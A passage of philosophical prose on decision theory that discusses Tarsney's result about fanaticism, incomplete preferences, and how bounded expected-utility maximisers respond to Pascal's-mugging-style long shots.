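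Tarsney proves that no theory can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in these cases if it avoids circular preferences, respects a minimal dominance principle and allows that any outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney therefore recommends that people who dislike fanaticism allow incomplete preferences, so that an agent may rank neither the sure benefit nor the long shot above the other. An expected-utility maximiser can't do this, because it compares every pair of options. If its bounds are widened until 10³⁰ lives are far from both, it will take the billion lives. But more extreme futures would bring the problem back, and wider bounds would also let a mugger succeed at smaller probabilities.
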